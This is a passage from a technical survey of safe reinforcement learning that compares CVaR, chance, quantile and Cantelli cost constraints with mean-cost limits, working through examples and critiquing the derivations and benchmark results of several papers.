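The ν rule is sound and close to Prashanth's running estimate. The λ rule does not compute the CVaR, because it adds the average cost to ν, whereas the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula adds the average excess over ν divided by 1 − α. On the ten costs from earlier, ν is 4 and the average is 3.1, so the rule uses 7.1 although the CVaR is 9. With a limit of 8, λ would fall while the policy was violating its constraint. For a policy that costs 5 in every episode, the rule uses 10, twice the true CVaR.

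In the simulated task, a TurtleBot3 robot with a laser scanner has 300 steps to reach its goal among eight obstacles. The cost is 1 for each step within half a metre of an obstacle, α is 0.9 and the limit is 10. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 increased VIA's success rate from 86% to 98.3% and cut collisions from 12% to 1.7%. All the baselines, including CVaR-CPO and WCSAC, ran on the same TD3 base, so their results do not show how the original versions would perform.

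After training, the method checks whether the policy remains safe when the robot's observations contain errors. For each state on a recorded path, the tool POLAR bounds the actions the policy could choose if each input were off by up to 0.01. The method then simulates nine actions within those bounds for one control interval and counts the state as safe if none leads to a collision. The bounds are rigorous, but the collision check covers only those nine actions and a single interval. The check also fixes the allowance at its starting value, although the allowance changes during a real episode.

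VIA had the highest share of safe states, at 99.1%. TD3 without any constraint reached 98.4%, ahead of WCSAC at 95.6% and CVaR-CPO at 94.1%. The results other than VIA's do not support the paper's conclusion that training with a CVaR constraint makes policies easier to verify.

In 500 trials on a real Jackal robot, VIA had a success rate of 90% and a collision rate of 8%, nearly five times the rate in simulation. The share of safe states hardly changed, at 99.2%, so the check did not detect the extra collisions.

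## Constraining the percentile itself: chance and quantile constraints

Some failures, such as losing a data packet or hitting an obstacle with a robot, either happen or don't. For these, a chance constraint, P(J ≥ β) ≤ 1−α, fits better than a CVaR limit.

### The original chance-constrained algorithms

Chow and colleagues derived chance-constrained versions of both their policy gradient and their actor-critic algorithm. They set γ = 1 because in engineering a later threat often matters as much as an immediate one. Their derivation writes α for the cost limit and β for the permitted probability, and their experiments swap the two back. In the notation used here, the Lagrangian is:

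L(θ, λ) = E[G] + λ ( P(J ≥ β) − (1 − α) )

The fixed limit β now marks where the tail begins, so the algorithm needs no VaR variable ν. (The printed problem also minimises over the cost limit. This must be a leftover from the CVaR version, since raising the limit far enough would satisfy any constraint.) Each round, the algorithm runs N episodes and makes two updates:

θ ← Γ[ θ − ζ₂ · (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ ( Gᵢ + λ · 1{Jᵢ ≥ β} ) ]

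λ ← Γ[ λ + ζ₁ ( share of episodes with Jᵢ ≥ β − (1 − α) ) ]

Two timescales are enough, with θ updated faster than λ. In the ten-cost example, with β = 6, α = 0.8 and λ = 2, the episodes costing 8 and 10 each get a penalty weight of 2, and the other eight get none. Under the CVaR constraint with ν at the VaR of 4, the same two episodes would have weights of 40 and 60. Exactly two episodes in ten reach the limit β, which is the fraction 1 − α that the constraint allows, so λ does not change.

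By Theorem 13, the policy converges almost surely to a locally optimal policy for the chance-constrained problem. The theorem has the same assumptions as the CVaR theorem, except that some policy must now keep P(J ≥ β) strictly below 1−α. The proof reuses the CVaR proof's steps for θ and λ.

Dropping ν also removes some of the weak points in that proof. The probability of reaching β is an ordinary average over episodes, so it is linear in their probabilities, and there is no duality gap if policies can randomise and can track the cost so far. In the earlier two-action example, where the risky action costs 10 with probability 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 5, the constraint is 0.2p ≤ 0.1, so p can be at most 0.5. The Lagrangian is

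L = 1 − p + λ(0.2p − 0.1)

At λ = 5 it equals 0.5 for every p, which is also the lowest objective cost within the limit. The trap at p = 1 also disappears, because any λ above 5 pushes the policy away from the risky action. But the settled policy still jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 as λ passes 5, and the proof assumes it changes continuously.

#### The actor-critic version

The actor-critic algorithm keeps the extra state variable s, but s now starts at the cost limit β instead of a learned ν. With γ = 1, each step subtracts its constraint cost from s. When the episode ends, the agent incurs a final cost of λ if s ≤ 0 and nothing otherwise. With β = 6, step costs of 4, 0 and 3 take s from 6 to −1, so the final cost is λ. Step costs of 4, 0 and 1 leave s at 1, so there is no final cost.

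The critic, the policy and the multiplier all update once per episode, with the critic changing fastest and the multiplier slowest. The critic and the policy sum their updates over all the steps of the episode. The multiplier rises by αζ₁ after an episode that reaches the limit and falls by (1−α)ζ₁ after any other.

Theorem 14 covers the convergence of the critic. By Theorem 15, the policy converges almost surely to a local optimum if the critic's features are linearly independent and its error goes to zero. This theorem has a practical advantage over its CVaR counterpart because, without discounting, every visit to a state has the same weight. The agent can therefore learn from ordinary whole episodes instead of sampling from a discounted distribution.

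### What the indicator ignores

With a cost limit of 6, episodes with costs of 0 and 5.9 both get no penalty, so the agent gets no signal that it is close to the limit. If every episode is over the limit, as may happen early in training, they all get the same weight λ. The penalty's expected gradient is then zero, however large λ becomes, until some episode happens to end below the limit.

The size of an overrun doesn't matter either, and an agent that observes s can exploit this. In the junction example, an episode begins with a cost of 0 or, with probability 0.2, a cost of 6, and the fast route then adds 4. Under the constraint P(J ≥ 6) ≤ 0.2, episodes that begin with a cost of 6 have already reached the limit, so the best policy takes the fast route in them as well. It satisfies the constraint, but the worst fifth of episodes cost 10 instead of 6. Similarly, in the 2018 stopping experiment,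 the chance-constrained actor-critic satisfied its constraint, but the average cost of its worst episodes rose.

Violations are also rare by design. At α = 0.98, a policy exactly at the limit produces no violations in about 13% of batches of 100 episodes, and the penalty gradient for those batches is zero. The gradient estimate gets worse as the policy becomes safer, because there are even fewer violations to learn from.

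### Quantile-constrained policy optimization

Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put the percentile in the Lagrangian. They replace the constraint P(J > β) ≤ 1−α with the equivalent VaR(J) ≤ β. Chow and colleagues count an episode costing exactly β as a violation, but Jung, Cho and colleagues do not. The gradient for the multiplier λ is now the VaR minus β, which is in units of cost. For the ten costs at α = 0.9, the VaR is 8, so a limit of 6 gives a gradient of 2. Lowering the cost of 8 to 7 would reduce the gradient to 1 without changing the share of episodes over the limit.

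The two constraints allow the same policies, but their Lagrangians behave differently. In the two-action example, the VaR is 0 up to p = 0.5 and 10 beyond it, so it has no useful gradient. The best value of the Lagrangian is 0.25, although the true optimum is 0.5. Jung and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the cost has a smooth, strictly increasing distribution function. Many safety benchmarks do not meet this assumption because their cost is a count of unsafe steps.

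#### Turning a percentile into a sum of costs

The policy gradient theorem applies to an expected sum of per-step costs, and a percentile is not one. Jung and colleagues therefore add an artificial cost to each step, chosen so that the expected total is close to the percentile:

c̃ = (w − 1) · ( D + γ q(x′) )

Here q(x′) is the percentile of the remaining cost from the next state. The weight w is the probability density of ending at the current state's percentile after this step, divided by the average of that density over all possible steps, so the weights average 1.

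The derivation treats the distribution function as a straight line near the percentile and assumes deterministic transitions. The resulting error is at most εR/((1 − ε)(1 − γ)), where ε measures the departure from a straight line and R bounds how much the percentile can change from one state to the next. With ε = 0.1, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 11, compared with a cost limit of 15 in the experiments.

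The algorithm, QCPO, computes c̃ under the old policy and keeps it fixed while PPO updates the new one. To justify this, Jung and colleagues assume that c̃ changes by at most a constant times the KL divergence between the two policies. This is much stronger than the mild continuity condition they describe, because for small changes the divergence shrinks with the square of the change in the policy, whereas c̃ generally changes in proportion to it.

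The difference can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, neither action has an immediate cost, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The 90th percentile of the remaining cost is 10, and the distribution functions are linear near that value.

| | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of the cost after the action | 13 | 9 |
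| Density at a cost of 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Weight w | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Surrogate cost, w × percentile | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Surrogate cost minus 10 | −3.5 | 3.5 |
| Actual effect on the percentile, w × (percentile − 10) | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The surrogate costs average 10, so the surrogate gives the right percentile for the current policy. But it assigns the risky action too low a cost. If the agent raises that action's probability to 0.6, the surrogate falls to 9.3 while the true percentile rises to about 10.3. The risky action's costs are widely spread, so few of its episodes end exactly at 10, and this lowers its surrogate cost. The last row has the right signs and uses the weighted difference from Jung and colleagues' first theorem. Their guarantee that updates improve the Lagrangian depends on the faulty assumption.

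#### Estimating the tail, and the results

The weights require a probability density, but a network that predicts percentiles gives only separate points. QCPO fits a Weibull curve through the highest of them:

P(cost > x) = exp( −(x/b)^a )

Two more networks learn a and b for each state. The Weibull curve's tail can fall off more slowly than a Gaussian's. If the 80th percentile is 10 and the 90th is 15, the Weibull fit puts the 99th at about 33, compared with about 27 for a Gaussian through the same two points.

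Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on three Safety Gym-style navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15, using ten seeds and permitted violation rates of 10% and 20%. PPO-Lagrangian kept the average cost near 15, but about 35% of its episodes exceeded the limit. WCSAC met the permitted rates only on the simplest task, although its CVaR constraint is stricter than a quantile constraint. QCPO stayed close to the permitted rates on all three tasks. On the simplest task, it also earned more reward than WCSAC at the same permitted rate, because it used up its cost allowance.

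So the method worked here despite the faulty surrogate, and λ may have compensated for part of the error. The results held even on the two tasks that place new goals at random, which violates the assumption of deterministic transitions. But the method has no built-in safety margin, so if it settles at the permitted rate, small fluctuations can take it above that rate.

### Changing the speed of the multiplier

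A multiplier that responds to the distance between the percentile and the limit can also make a policy too cautious. With a limit of 15 and an early percentile of 45, each update raises λ by 30 times its step size. If the percentile later drops to 10, each update lowers λ by only 5 times the step size, so reversing ten early updates takes sixty later ones. Costs are never negative, so the percentile can be at most 15 below the limit, but there is no such bound on how far above the limit it can be.

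*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this imbalance. At each epoch, the method uses sampling to estimate how the policy's percentile is distributed around the limit. It then uses that estimate to adjust the step size for λ, with separate rates for raising and lowering it. The idea resembles the loss that trains quantile critics. It is meant to bring λ down faster from a large value, so that the policy recovers sooner from excessive caution.

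This changes how fast λ moves but not the constraint, so it adds no conservatism. Making λ fall faster can even reduce safety. With decreases at twice the step size of increases, λ would have no net change if the percentile were 2 above the limit half of the time and 1 below it the other half, even though the percentile would be above the limit on average.

### Bounding the probability with a mean and a variance

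*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* avoids both the indicator and the percentile. Its method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean M and variance σ². If M is below β, then

P(J ≥ β) ≤ σ² / ( σ² + (β − M)² )

Canary requires the right-hand side to be at most 1−α, which is the same as

M + σ √( α/(1 − α) ) ≤ β

This is TRC's formula with the distribution-free factor in place of the Gaussian one. It is the tightest possible bound based only on the mean and variance. It also bounds the CVaR, so any policy that keeps it within the limit keeps the CVaR within the limit too.

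At α = 0.98 the factor is 7, so the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost. On the ten costs with β = 6, the bound is 55%, although only 20% of episodes reach the limit. The two-action example shows how the three constraints compare:

| Constraint with β = 5, α = 0.9 | Largest allowed p | Lowest objective cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR | 0.25 | 0.75 |
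| Cantelli | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The bound is sometimes tight. For example, if J is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise, and β = 1, the bound equals the collision probability.

#### The trust-region update

For the update, Canary writes the constraint without a square root:

B = α/(1 − α) · σ² − (β − M)² ≤ 0

Because of the squaring, a policy can satisfy the constraint on B while exceeding the cost limit in every episode. For example, a policy whose episode cost is always 20 has zero variance, so B is −196 at a limit of 6. Canary therefore also requires M ≤ β.

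Canary estimates E[J²] with its augmented state. The variance also depends on M², which is the square of an average and cannot be written as a sum of per-step costs, so Canary squares the usual trust-region estimate of M.

Each update then maximises the estimated reward subject to both constraints and a bound on the KL divergence. If no permitted step brings the mean within its limit, Canary takes the step that lowers the mean the most. If the mean can meet its limit but B cannot, Canary lowers B as far as possible while keeping the mean within its limit.

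The paper bounds how far one ordinary update can overshoot. For the mean, the overshoot is at most √(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest average cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 440. The bound is infinite for the undiscounted costs used in the experiments, so it gives no guarantee for them.

#### Noise and conservatism

The main argument for Canary over the other constraints is that its estimates are less noisy. The paper measures noise by relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. Under several regularity assumptions, relative variance is inversely proportional to the number of episodes that contribute to the estimate. With 1,000 episodes and α = 0.98, about 20 contribute to a CVaR estimate. If the policy violates the limit in 0.2% of episodes, only about two contribute to the indicator. Every episode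 with a non-zero cost contributes to Canary's estimate, which means nearly all 1,000 on a task that limits energy use. On the icy grid, where tighter limits made CVaR-CPO's estimates noisier, Canary's relative variance stayed flat and the indicator's grew.

The advantage depends on most episodes having some cost. If the only cost comes from a collision in 1% of episodes, Canary also learns from just 1% of them. Chow and colleagues recommend chance constraints for this type of well-defined failure. A few very large costs could create a similar problem, because they dominate the average of J².

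The paper also tests Canary at a range of permitted violation rates on the icy grid, with a limit of 15 and 500 seeds. Canary was conservative, with actual rates settling at a quarter to half of the permitted ones. Violations fell from 30% to 10% of episodes in about 20,000 steps at every setting, so a lower permitted rate did not slow this part of training.

This margin can come from the inequality itself or from training that stops short of the constraint boundary. On the battery and point-robot tasks, every seed ended with B above zero, so no final policy met the Cantelli constraint. Their typical margins were 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations, below the required seven, so their low violation rates come from the looseness of the inequality. On the icy grid, 22 of 30 seeds ended inside the boundary, so training added to the margin. Across the three tasks, 82 of 90 seeds kept violations below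 the permitted 2%, but Canary earned less reward than CVaR-CPO on each task.

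## CVaR constraints compared with limits on average cost

Papers that propose a CVaR constraint usually compare it with a mean-cost method at the same cost limit, but that limit is stricter when applied to the CVaR. For Gaussian costs at α = 0.9, the CVaR is the mean plus about 1.755 standard deviations. A policy with a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 has a CVaR of 23.5, while one with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10 has a CVaR of 32.5. Both policies satisfy a limit of 25 on the mean, but only the first satisfies the same limit on the CVaR, even though the second has a lower average cost.

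The CVaR is never below the mean, so a CVaR limit is at least as strict as a mean limit of the same value. Keswani and colleagues prove that, given the same episode costs, the CVaR rule raises the multiplier λ at least as much as the mean-cost rule, or lowers it by no more. They present this as an advantage of CVaR, but lowering a mean limit from 25 to 15 also adds 10 to every violation signal. A comparison at equal limits therefore cannot separate the benefit of constraining the tail from the benefit of being stricter. A fair test would train the mean-cost method at several limits and then compare rewards between policies with the same measured CVaR.

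### When a CVaR limit amounts to a lower mean limit

The CVaR constraint CVaR ≤ β is the same as mean cost ≤ β − gap, where the gap is the difference between the CVaR and the mean cost. If every policy the agent might learn has the same gap, the CVaR constraint is just a mean-cost constraint with a lower limit. For example, if costs are normally distributed and the CVaR is the average of the worst 10% of them, a CVaR limit of 25 is equivalent to a mean limit of 7.45 when every policy has a standard deviation of 10, and to a mean limit of 21.5 when the standard deviation is 2.

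A CVaR limit is equivalent to a limit on the mean if policies with a higher mean also have a higher CVaR, even when the gap between the two varies. For a count of rare, independent violations, the variance roughly equals the mean M, so the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of M + 1.755√M, and a CVaR limit of 25 matches a mean limit of about 17.6.

A CVaR limit can be equivalent to a limit on average cost even when the cost comes from rare disasters. Suppose that a collision costs 100, nothing else has a cost, and policies differ only in how often they collide. If a share p of episodes ends in a collision, with p at most 0.1, the mean is 100p and the CVaR at α = 0.9 is 1,000p. A CVaR limit of 25 and a mean limit of 2.5 therefore both allow p to reach 2.5%. More generally, if costs are never negative, the tail contributes (1 − α) × CVaR to the mean, so keeping the mean at or below (1 − α)β always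 keeps the CVaR at or below β. On many tasks, though, that mean limit would be much stricter than necessary.

The 2021 results for WCSAC resemble the collision case. At α = 0.9, nearly all of its mean cost of 1.4 came from the worst tenth of episodes, so a method that constrained only the mean cost, and kept it at 1.4, would have had a CVaR no higher than WCSAC's, apart from rounding. The SAC-Lagrangian baseline had a mean cost of 14.3 under its limit of 15, so the experiment compared policies whose average costs differed tenfold.

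The equivalence fails when the agent can accept a higher mean in exchange for a smaller spread. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, the first version of the Cantelli paper, built a grid task around this choice. A snow tile always costs 2. An ice tile costs 0.5, plus another 10 with probability 0.1, for an average of 1.5. For a route of six tiles, this gives:

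| Route | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.95 | Episodes costing 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six snow tiles | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| Six ice tiles | 9 | 26.4 | 11.4% |

A CVaR limit of 15 allows only the snow route. A mean limit of 12 or more allows both routes, and a mean limit between 9 and 12 allows only the ice route. Tightening the mean limit therefore rules out the safer snow route first.

In the five-seed experiment, CPO with a limit on average cost chose a short route over ice. The version of CPO that used the Cantelli inequality switched entirely to snow, and CPPO met its tail limit on average but still had violations. Tangri and Calliess attribute the first agent's choice to the lower average cost of ice. However, ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, also chose the ice route, so CPO may have chosen it only because it was shorter.

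Where the two constraints coincide, the mean limit can be easier to learn. In the revised paper, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess show that the gradients of the mean cost and of their own constraint become less noisy as more episodes have any cost, whereas a CVaR constraint depends on the few episodes in the tail. In the collision example, the mean limit doesn't have this advantage, because both constraints depend on the same few collisions.

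A lower limit on mean cost is hard to choose in practice, however, because the right value depends on the gap between the mean and the CVaR, which in turn depends on the policy that training will produce. Finding that value may take several full training runs, each followed by a measurement of the tail. A CVaR limit expresses the requirement directly, which would suit the insurers that Jung and colleagues mention, who base premiums on the CVaR of undesirable events.

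### Experiments with both kinds of method

The benchmark in the revised Cantelli paper compares tail constraints only with one another, not with limits on average cost. Its CPO baseline receives a cost of 1 if an episode exceeds the cost limit and 0 otherwise, and must keep the average at or below 0.02, so it constrains the probability of a violation.

Tangri and Calliess tuned only CPPO, starting with 12 combinations of settings per task, and used default settings for CPO, CVaR-CPO and their own method, Canary. On the icy grid, every CPPO combination left between 32% and 37% of episodes above the limit. On the battery task, stronger penalties helped up to a point and then destabilised the multiplier, and the best violation rate was still about twice the permitted 2%. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain CPPO's results.

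*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* includes two mean-cost methods and runs every method on the same TD3 base with five seeds. One of the two, RCPO, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward.

| Method | What it limits | Success | Collisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | – |
| SAC-Lagrangian | mean cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 |
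| RCPO | mean cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 |

The paper attributes SAC-Lagrangian's collisions to a constraint that does not address tail risk. But RCPO has the same kind of constraint and collided less often than both earlier CVaR methods. The choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the choice between constraining the mean and constraining the CVaR. VIA did better than RCPO, though their collision rates are close. If these rates come from the 10 test routes and five seeds, 4% is two collisions in 50 runs.

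VIA is also partly a mean-cost method, because its multiplier rule in effect limits the average cost to β − ν. Its policy update still uses a tail estimate from the cost critic, so the comparison cannot show which of the two produced the improvement.

The cost in this task is also a poor measure of danger. It increases only on steps near an obstacle, and a collision ends the episode, so a robot that crashes quickly has a low cost. SAC-Lagrangian collided in 36% of runs, but its average cost was only 3.52. If the two mean-cost methods had the same limit of 10 as the CVaR methods, their average costs were far below it, and their constraints had little effect by the end of training.

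*BCPPO* compares seven methods on five tasks, with five seeds per task and one million steps per run. PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS (a simpler alternative to CPO that avoids its second-order calculations) limit the mean cost. A PPO weighted towards high-cost episodes, a PPO with a quantile cost critic, and WCSAC target the tail. BCPPO limits only the mean cost, but it also discourages actions for which its five cost critics make different predictions. No other method had both a higher average reward and a lower CVaR than BCPPO on any task, so none of the three tail methods clearly beat a method whose only limit is on the mean. This result is limited, because a method that does well on only one measure can still avoid being beaten on both. The paper claims a clear win over all six alternatives only on the box-pushing task.

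The costs in this study are also artificial. Each step has a small cost for large actions, plus a spike when the length of the observation vector exceeds 15. The paper acknowledges that this threshold has no common physical meaning across the five tasks. The threshold is designed to produce rare high costs, but these do not correspond to accidents.

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad (2023)* reports that PPO with a Gaussian CVaR constraint at α = 0.5 earned more reward at a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian in two environments. If PPO-Lagrangian met its limit, the CVaR policy also met that limit, so PPO-Lagrangian had not found its optimum. The paper also adapts its own method, which imitates good episodes, to CVaR. An episode counts as good if its reward is high enough and its cost plus 0.80σ is within the limit, where σ is the standard deviation of cost over the collected episodes. Since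 σ is the same for every episode in the batch, this rule lowers the cost limit for each episode by 0.80σ.

Lee and colleagues did not include a baseline that limits average cost, although on their navigation tasks a suitably lower limit on average cost would have permitted the same policies.

### Mean-cost methods with a lower limit

Few experiments give the mean-cost method a tighter limit. Kim and Oh did so in their TRC experiments, but reported results only for the limit with the best score, so their results don't show how much reward each method earns at the same CVaR.

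*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) comes closer to the missing control. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard mean-cost methods on Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25, then tested each final policy for 100 episodes without action noise. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst ten episodes is at most 25. The table below shows the results for the point-robot goal task at level 1, with three or four training runs per method. The last column is not in the paper, but is calculated from the mean and the CVaR.

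| Method | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.9 | Mean cost of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |

Only CPO met the limit on mean cost, but its CVaR was higher than that of three methods whose mean costs were more than twice as high. Its ten worst episodes accounted for about three quarters of its total cost. On two harder navigation tasks, the tested policies had CVaRs between 246 and 455.

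Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger constraints on the same goal task. One switches between earning reward and reducing danger, depending on whether a learned critic rates the current state as safe. Another adds the remaining cost budget to the state, as in Sauté RL. The other two use the tail, one to set the multiplier and the other to train a quantile critic as well. None of the resulting policies was tail-safe. As the penalties became stronger, the reward fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. The multiplier in one of the tail methods may have been especially noisy, because it was based on the worst tenth of the last ten episodes, which is a single episode.

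The velocity tasks gave the opposite result. Tetteh and Fleming trained ordinary Lagrangian methods with lower cost limits on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks with the worst initial tails, and the methods became tail-safe without a collapse in reward. Their own method, OQ-SAC, which uses a quantile cost critic, did the same, as did a version that used only the mean cost. Controlling the tail on these tasks therefore did not require the CVaR.

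A possible reason is that in the velocity tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), only steps above the speed limit add cost, so running slightly slower reduces the cost of nearly every episode and loses little reward. Tetteh and Fleming similarly argue from their episode data that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In their navigation tasks, safe episodes were either rare or earned little reward. They tested this explanation by varying the number of hazards, but used only one seed.

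The study does not show which constraint is better at the same CVaR. It treats rewards as comparable without giving a numerical threshold. OQ-SAC also uses a fixed λ that the researchers choose for each task, about 20 to 30 for velocity and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation. A user of OQ-SAC therefore sets a penalty instead of a cost limit and has to check the tail of the cost distribution afterwards.

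### What mean-cost methods reached in 2026

Mean-cost methods have also improved since most of the CVaR papers chose their baselines. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, address the slow reaction of the multiplier. When the average cost exceeds its limit by an amount g, their method adds to λ a temporary extra weight of

a · g / ‖∇g‖²

where ∇g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the policy parameters and a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that an update should remove. With a = 0.3 and g = 5, the extra weight is 0.375 if the gradient has length 2, but only 0.015 if it has length 10. The correction is therefore gentle where a small policy change already has a large effect on cost. It disappears when the policy meets the limit, so it does not change which policies are optimal.

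Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 mean-cost methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using one code library, five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table lists some of their results alongside those of SL-SAC, Keswani and colleagues' method, which limits the CVaR at α = 0.5, also to 25. Each cell gives the reward followed by the cost.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SL-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
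| Ant velocity | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,104 (3.6) |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,828 (0.0) |
| Humanoid velocity | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 5,184 (0.0) |
| Hopper velocity | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,293 (12.5) |
| Swimmer velocity | 91.4 (4.8) | 64.3 (30.5) | 13.1 (2.4) |
| Car goal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 22.2 (10.1) |
| Point goal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 11.0 (16.9) |

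SL-SAC earned less reward than CSPO on six of the seven tasks. The gap ranged from 4% on Ant to 86% on Swimmer, and was 54% on Point goal. SL-SAC had a much lower cost on Ant, but on Hopper CSPO had a higher reward and a lower cost. These differences are only a rough guide to how much a tail constraint reduces reward, because the two studies used different code and SL-SAC reuses old data while CSPO does not.

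The reported costs are also not directly comparable. Belouadah and colleagues report interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results. This is a reasonable way to summarise noisy training runs, but it leaves out the highest costs, which matter most for the tail. They do not report the CVaR, and their measures of safety during training use the average cost of each epoch. These include how often that average exceeds the limit after the first 30% of training and how many epochs the policy takes to recover.

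A method whose average cost is close to its limit will usually exceed a CVaR limit of the same value. CSPO's average cost on Point goal is 23.7, for example. If the cost were Gaussian, its standard deviation would have to be below 0.75 for the CVaR at α = 0.9 to stay within 25. CSPO might have a much smaller tail if it were trained with a lower limit, but Belouadah and colleagues measured only reward and average cost when they tested stricter limits.

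Results for the same baseline also differ widely between studies. On the point-robot goal task, PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 21.8 and a mean cost of 22.0 in the CSPO comparison, but a reward of 10.2 and a mean cost of 55 in Tetteh and Fleming's. Part of the difference may come from evaluation, since one study averages over the last 100 training epochs and the other tests the final policy without action noise. A CVaR method could look much better or worse than PPO-Lagrangian depending on which version of the baseline it is compared with.

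### How the limit and the risk level affect the results

Raising α at a fixed limit makes the constraint stricter, but the effect on performance depends on the task. A higher α raised VIA's success rate because collisions end the episode in that task, so avoiding them also helps the robot reach its goal. In the 2021 WCSAC experiment, where the goal is near a hazard, a higher α reduced the average reward.

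The limit can also change the ranking of methods. In the first version of their paper, Tangri and Calliess tested a four-legged robot with a battery of either 500 or 50 units and allowed the battery to run out in at most 10% of episodes. With the large battery, the untrained robot was already safe, and their method never emptied the battery during training, while CPO and CPPO sometimes did. With the small battery, the untrained robot was unsafe, and CPO and CPPO struggled to earn any reward within the limit. The methods therefore differed mainly in violations with the large battery, but they differed greatly in reward with the small one.

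The cleanest comparison of the two constraints so far is an ablation of Kim and Oh's off-policy version of TRC. The ablation changed only α, and the CVaR version had fewer violations on three of five tasks. Repeating it with a lower limit for the mean-cost version would show whether the CVaR version had fewer violations because it constrained the tail or because its constraint was stricter.
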